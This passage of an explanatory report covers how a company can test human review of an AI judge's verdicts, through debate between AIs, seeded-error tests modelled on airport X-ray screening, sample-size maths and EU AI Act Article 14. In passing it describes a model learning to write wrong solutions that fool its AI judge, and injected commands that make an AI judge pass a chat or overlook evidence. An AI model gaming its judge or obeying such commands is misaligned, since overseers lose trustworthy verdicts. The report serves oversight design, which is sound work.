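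Debate is meant to narrow a large disagreement to one small point. One AI makes a claim, the other picks the part it disputes, and they repeat this until the reviewer can check what remains. A false claim must contain a false part, so a perfect opponent can always lead the reviewer to it. Early versions of the argument require an AI that can already solve the problem, but *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that the theory should instead be about what the AI can learn.

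The opponent has to be able to find the evidence. If neither debater can see the action log, neither can reveal that an agent acted without permission. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, cite a finding that debate without special training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a comparison of four oversight games described in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate did best, but every method worked less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

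The two debaters must also not share a fault. Most experiments use two copies of one model, so an injected command that makes one debater ignore line 4 may make the other ignore it too.

A debate opponent that quotes the right line still depends on the reviewer to recognise its importance. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* separates two ways a check can fail. The check may pass a false claim even when the person does it correctly, or the person may do it incorrectly. If the first happens at most 20 percent of the time and the second at most 10 percent, a false claim survives one check at most 30 percent of the time. Three independent checks would reduce that limit to 2.7 percent. But three rounds of a debate aren't independent if the same missing context misleads the reviewer each time.

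The debate format has to stop debaters from winning by means other than being right. Kenton and colleagues trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a weaker AI judge decided its reward. Without an opponent, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When another copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's best accuracy rose from 72.6 to 74.7 percent. When the model was rewarded for answers that were actually correct, it reached 77.3 percent.

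This worked only after the researchers set length limits of up to 150 words on the critiques. Without a limit, the critic wrote increasingly long objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues warn that the limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a complicated flaw. No people took part, and the judge could see the whole solution, so the experiment is better evidence that debate protects against persuasive errors than that it uncovers hidden sources.

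If the company tried debate on its uncertain cases, it should give both AIs the complete transcript, policy and action log. Software should add the line number and speaker to every quotation and let the reviewer open the surrounding lines. The company should also keep its fixed search of the transcript, in case neither AI mentions line 4.

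## Testing a review screen with known errors

The catch rates in the experiments come from other people's AI systems, cases and reviewers. An organisation can measure its own catch rate by adding verdicts it knows to be wrong (seeded errors) to the review queue and counting how many its reviewers overturn. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, successful oversight depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can identify them and how well the available interventions work. Seeded errors test the first two together, on the screen that reviewers use.

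### Threat image projection at airports

Airports have long tested their security screeners this way. In threat image projection, or TIP, software inserts a prerecorded image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener spots it. Airports typically do this with 1 to 4 percent of bags. When the screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image. TIP gives screeners regular feedback and is also meant to counter the prevalence effect, since real bombs almost never appear.

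Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the screeners' threat image projection (TIP) scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose TIP score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50 percent higher odds of finding the item in a covert test.

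Screeners found only 79 percent of the items in the covert tests, less than their TIP scores would suggest. Scores on seeded errors can therefore show which reviewers are better or whether performance has changed, but a score of 90 percent doesn't mean that reviewers catch 90 percent of real errors.

The average TIP score also rose over the four years, which left less room for differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues could not tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had grown familiar with the images, although the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. Their study is good evidence that TIP measures detection, but it doesn't show that TIP improves detection, because they did not compare screeners who worked with and without it.

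Seeded errors can also look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 screeners search images from a threat image projection system. About one image in six had a visible flaw, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Poor alignment made threats slightly easier to find. The researchers estimate that without it, the miss rate at the airport would rise from 11.7 to 12.8 percent.

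A seeded transcript could have similar giveaways, such as one sentence in a different style from the rest of the chat. Reviewers might then learn to recognise edited transcripts without getting better at finding breaches.

The TIP system recorded how many projected threats each screener found but did not provide usable data on false alarms, so Buser and colleagues could not calculate d′. A company testing a review screen can avoid this problem by including correct verdicts.

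### Building the test

The customer-service company should first list the manipulations it wants reviewers to catch. For the identity rule, the list might include a typed command telling the AI judge to pass the chat, an account detail disclosed before the check, an action that appears only in the log, and a rubric with the word "before" deleted. The test doesn't measure whether reviewers would catch manipulations that aren't on the list.

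The next step is to build matched pairs of correct and wrong verdicts. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, recommends establishing the answer independently, keeping a verified reference and making one known change. The company could take a transcript where the agent completed the identity check before mentioning the balance, have two people confirm that it complies with the policy, and make a copy where the balance comes first. It could then label both "pass", which would be right for the original and wrong for the copy. If reviewers overturn the verdict equally often on both versions, they aren't noticing the breach.

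Each reviewer should see only one version of a pair, because anyone who saw both could spot the edit by comparing them. Riz à Porta and colleagues used their X-ray images both with and without the projected threat, but showed each participant only one version. The company also needs pairs with a "fail" verdict, to measure how often reviewers clear agents who were wrongly failed.

The explanations, summaries and excerpts should come from the company's real system. The company can run each altered transcript through the AI judge and show reviewers whatever text the judge produces. If the judge correctly returns "fail", the company can instruct it to argue for a "pass", but someone should check that the text doesn't reveal the error, as some explanations in Irons and colleagues' experiment did.

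The company should then assign reviewers to displays at random. If volunteers try the new screen first, for example, they may be more careful than their colleagues, and the company would mistake their care for an effect of the screen. If everyone uses several displays, the order should also be random, so that a display doesn't look better just because reviewers had more practice by the time they used it.

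Reviewers should know that the queue contains seeded cases, as the airport screeners did, but not which cases they are. A seeded case must never affect a real person. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, recommends a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether people trust a system too much. It limits this mode to test environments, because a planted error in a live system could lead to a real error. A company that seeds its live queue therefore needs software that discards decisions on seeded cases before they reach anyone's record.

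For every case, the software should record the decision, the time taken, the reviewer's confidence and whether the reviewer opened the source material. The company can then calculate the catch rate and false rejection rate for each display, and the catch rate for each manipulation. It should give reviewers no feedback until the comparison is over, because feedback would train them partway through the measurement.

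*Known Good, Known Bad* also compares neutral instructions with an explicit request to audit, which could help the company find out why reviewers miss errors. If reviewers catch many more errors when asked to look for them, the screen contains enough evidence, and the usual instructions or workload may be causing the misses. If they still miss most errors, the screen may lack the evidence or the reviewers may not know how to use it.

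The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the AI model, the screen or a large part of the staff. A new model can make different mistakes and produce more convincing explanations for them, even if the screen looks the same.

A test that adds known errors only at the review screen doesn't cover errors that never reach it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers plant flaws, such as code changes with a hidden backdoor, across all the activity of their AI agents and count how many escape both AI monitors and people. It reports that less than 0.01 percent of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review.

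The company has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its reviewers check a random 300 of 9,800 high-confidence verdicts, they see about 3 percent of those verdicts. With a catch rate of 74 percent, they would catch only about 2 percent of the manipulated verdicts in that group.

### What three displays would cost the company

Suppose someone has manipulated 100 of the week's 10,000 verdicts, the other 9,900 are right, and reviewers check all 10,000. The table uses the times published by Irons and colleagues and the catch and false rejection rates calculated earlier from their averages.

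| Display | Manipulated verdicts missed | Right verdicts overturned | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full document | about 26 | about 905 | about 127 |
| Excerpts | about 19 | about 1,570 | about 92 |
| Explanation | about 60 | about 190 | about 71 |

Reviewers work fastest and make the fewest false rejections when they see the explanation, but they miss more than twice as many manipulated verdicts as when they see the full document. They appear to miss the fewest with excerpts, which also save 35 hours compared with full documents.

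That saving disappears if someone has to recheck the overturned verdicts. At five minutes each, rechecking would take about 82 hours with full documents, 138 with excerpts and 19 with explanations, bringing the totals to about 209, 229 and 90 hours. Moving from explanations to full documents would take about 119 more hours a week and catch about 33 more manipulated verdicts, or one for every 3.6 extra hours.

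The hours are more useful for comparing displays than for planning staffing, because Irons and colleagues timed only correct judgments and excluded articles that participants finished in under 30 seconds. Their participants also checked facts from short news articles. The company's own transcripts would take 833 hours to read in full.

The error rates are even less certain. In the experiment, 30 percent of the answers were wrong, compared with 1 percent of the company's verdicts. People tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, so reviewers may miss far more manipulated verdicts than the table shows, but also overturn fewer correct ones. Nobody was trying to fool the participants, either.

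The company can deal with this by running two tests. It can first test the displays outside the live queue, with half the verdicts wrong, to find out quickly which one gives the highest d′. It can then seed errors into a few percent of the live queue to estimate the catch rate in ordinary work. Seeding makes errors more common, so that catch rate may hold only while the seeding continues.

### How many seeded errors are enough

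The number of seeded errors needed depends on the size of the difference the company wants to detect. If the catch rates with two displays are p₁ and p₂, and p̄ is their average, a standard formula for the number of seeded errors per display is:

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 sets the significance level at 5 percent, so the test has a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when none exists. The value 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a difference of the assumed size, at 80 percent. To distinguish catch rates of 60 and 80 percent, the company needs about 82 independent seeded errors per display, or 164 for two displays.

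Larger differences take fewer cases to detect. About 35 cases per display would be enough to distinguish the 74 percent catch rate with full documents from the 41 percent rate with explanations. Distinguishing the 74 percent rate with full documents from the 81 percent rate with excerpts would take about 560 per display. The company may reasonably decide that such a small difference isn't worth measuring and choose between those two displays by cost.

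A perfect score in a small test doesn't show that reviewers catch every error. If reviewers miss 5 percent of errors, the chance that they catch all of 60 seeded ones is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 percent. Reviewers who catch all 60 could therefore still have a miss rate of nearly 5 percent.

These calculations assume that every judgment is independent, which isn't true when the same reviewers judge many cases. Ten judgments by one careless reviewer reveal less about a display than one judgment each by ten reviewers. If each reviewer judges m seeded errors, the company should multiply the sample size by:

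1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ (rho) measures how similar one reviewer's results are to each other. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different reviewers, and 1 if they are identical. If ρ is 0.1 and each reviewer judges 10 seeded errors, the multiplier is 1.9, so the company needs 156 cases per display instead of 82. It can estimate ρ from a pilot test. It also needs a variety of errors, because testing 82 people on the same altered transcript would show only how hard that one error is to see.

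Seeding errors into the live queue produces these numbers slowly. If the company reviews 500 cases a week and seeds errors at 2.9 percent, the rate at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, it will get about 15 seeded cases a week. Comparing two displays with 156 seeded cases each would then take about five months, which is another reason to start testing outside the live queue.

Measuring individual reviewers takes even more data. Buser and colleagues assessed TIP scores by their reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. About 100 projected threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when scores have consequences for the person. If r₁ is the reliability of one test, the reliability of a test k times as long is:

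r₂ = kr₁ / (1 + (k − 1)r₁)

Raising reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 makes k about 3.9, so each screener would need roughly 390 projected threats. More are needed when the test is too easy. In the last half-year of the study, when scores were high, a reliability of 0.9 required 728 threats per screener, and nobody had seen that many. The company's 15 seeded errors a week are shared among all its reviewers, so it can use the results to judge its screen but shouldn't use them to set anyone's pay.

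### Signs that a screen is failing

Some warning signs appear in ordinary logs before a seeded test is complete. Reviewers may rarely open the source material, or they may approve verdicts faster than anyone could read the case. If a transcript takes five minutes to read and the typical approval takes 20 seconds, reviewers are usually approving verdicts without reading the full transcript. This matters most for a "pass" on a rule that covers the whole conversation.

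The company can also compare how often reviewers overturn verdicts with how often the judge is wrong, as *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends. If 1 percent of verdicts are wrong and reviewers overturn only 0.1 percent, they catch at most a tenth of the errors. A higher overturn rate is less informative, because reviewers may be overturning correct verdicts.

The most direct sign that a review screen is not working is that reviewers often agree with seeded errors. If they accept these wrong verdicts nearly as often as the matched correct ones, the screen is not helping them tell the two apart.

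Reviewers who doubt a wrong verdict can ask a colleague or open another document, but those who feel certain have no reason to. The company should therefore also compare reviewers' confidence on seeded errors with their confidence on the matched correct verdicts, since an average over all cases would hide the difference.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and felt confident even though they missed defects that produced no visible failure. They ran generic checks rather than checks that could have exposed those defects.

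In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), researchers redesigned a screen for checking an agent's work so that it listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. The new screen would have looked like a success if the researchers had measured only speed and confidence.

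### Why a warning is not enough

Warning reviewers that the AI can be wrong is easy, but it is weak evidence that a screen is safe. The medical students in Lyell and colleagues' study were warned and still followed incorrect alerts, and repeated warnings did not prevent over-reliance in Jain and colleagues' fact-checking experiment.

Warnings may work better when they concern a particular answer. Irons and colleagues cite research in which people trusted an AI less and were more accurate when it expressed uncertainty with phrases such as "I'm not sure". But a manipulated judge might express no uncertainty, so such warnings can't be the only protection.

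The company can test a warning as it would any other change to the screen, by showing it to a random half of the reviewers and checking whether their d′ is higher than the other half's.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name in Article 14, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include AI in certain regulated products and certain uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Annex III covers fields such as employment, as the law firm Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. If the customer-service company operates in the EU, its judge could well count as high-risk, because the verdicts affect employees' pay and promotion.

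The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires designs that people can effectively oversee while a system is in use, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools". The safeguards must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people overseeing it to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
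- remain aware of possible automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

For most remote biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must also separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it.

These requirements do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. The new date is December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such changes.

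Organisations already have a separate duty to support AI literacy among staff. The 2026 amendments softened it, and organisations don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Training reviewers about automation bias may help meet that duty, but it doesn't show that they can catch errors.

A seeded-error test would provide evidence about whether people can effectively oversee a system through a particular screen. AESIA's guide, which is not legally binding, recommends its forced-error mode specifically for the requirement on automation bias. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), published by the European Union's data protection supervisor, calls oversight effective when human involvement has a real, positive effect on outcomes, and the test also suits this definition. The document does not offer a legal interpretation.

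But a good result would not prove compliance. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, and the test would cover only the errors and working conditions that the company chose. It would not show that reviewers understand the system's limitations or can stop it safely, or that the system meets the Act's other requirements, such as risk management and record-keeping. A poor result would be more informative, because it would be hard to call oversight effective if reviewers missed most of the errors.

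A duty to make people aware of automation bias is difficult to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, examines this problem and argues that the Act's focus on providers, the organisations that supply AI systems, does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can test its review screen before selling it, but the company that buys the screen decides how many cases its reviewers must close each day and what happens when they disagree with the AI. That company therefore needs to run its own test, even if the provider's results are good.
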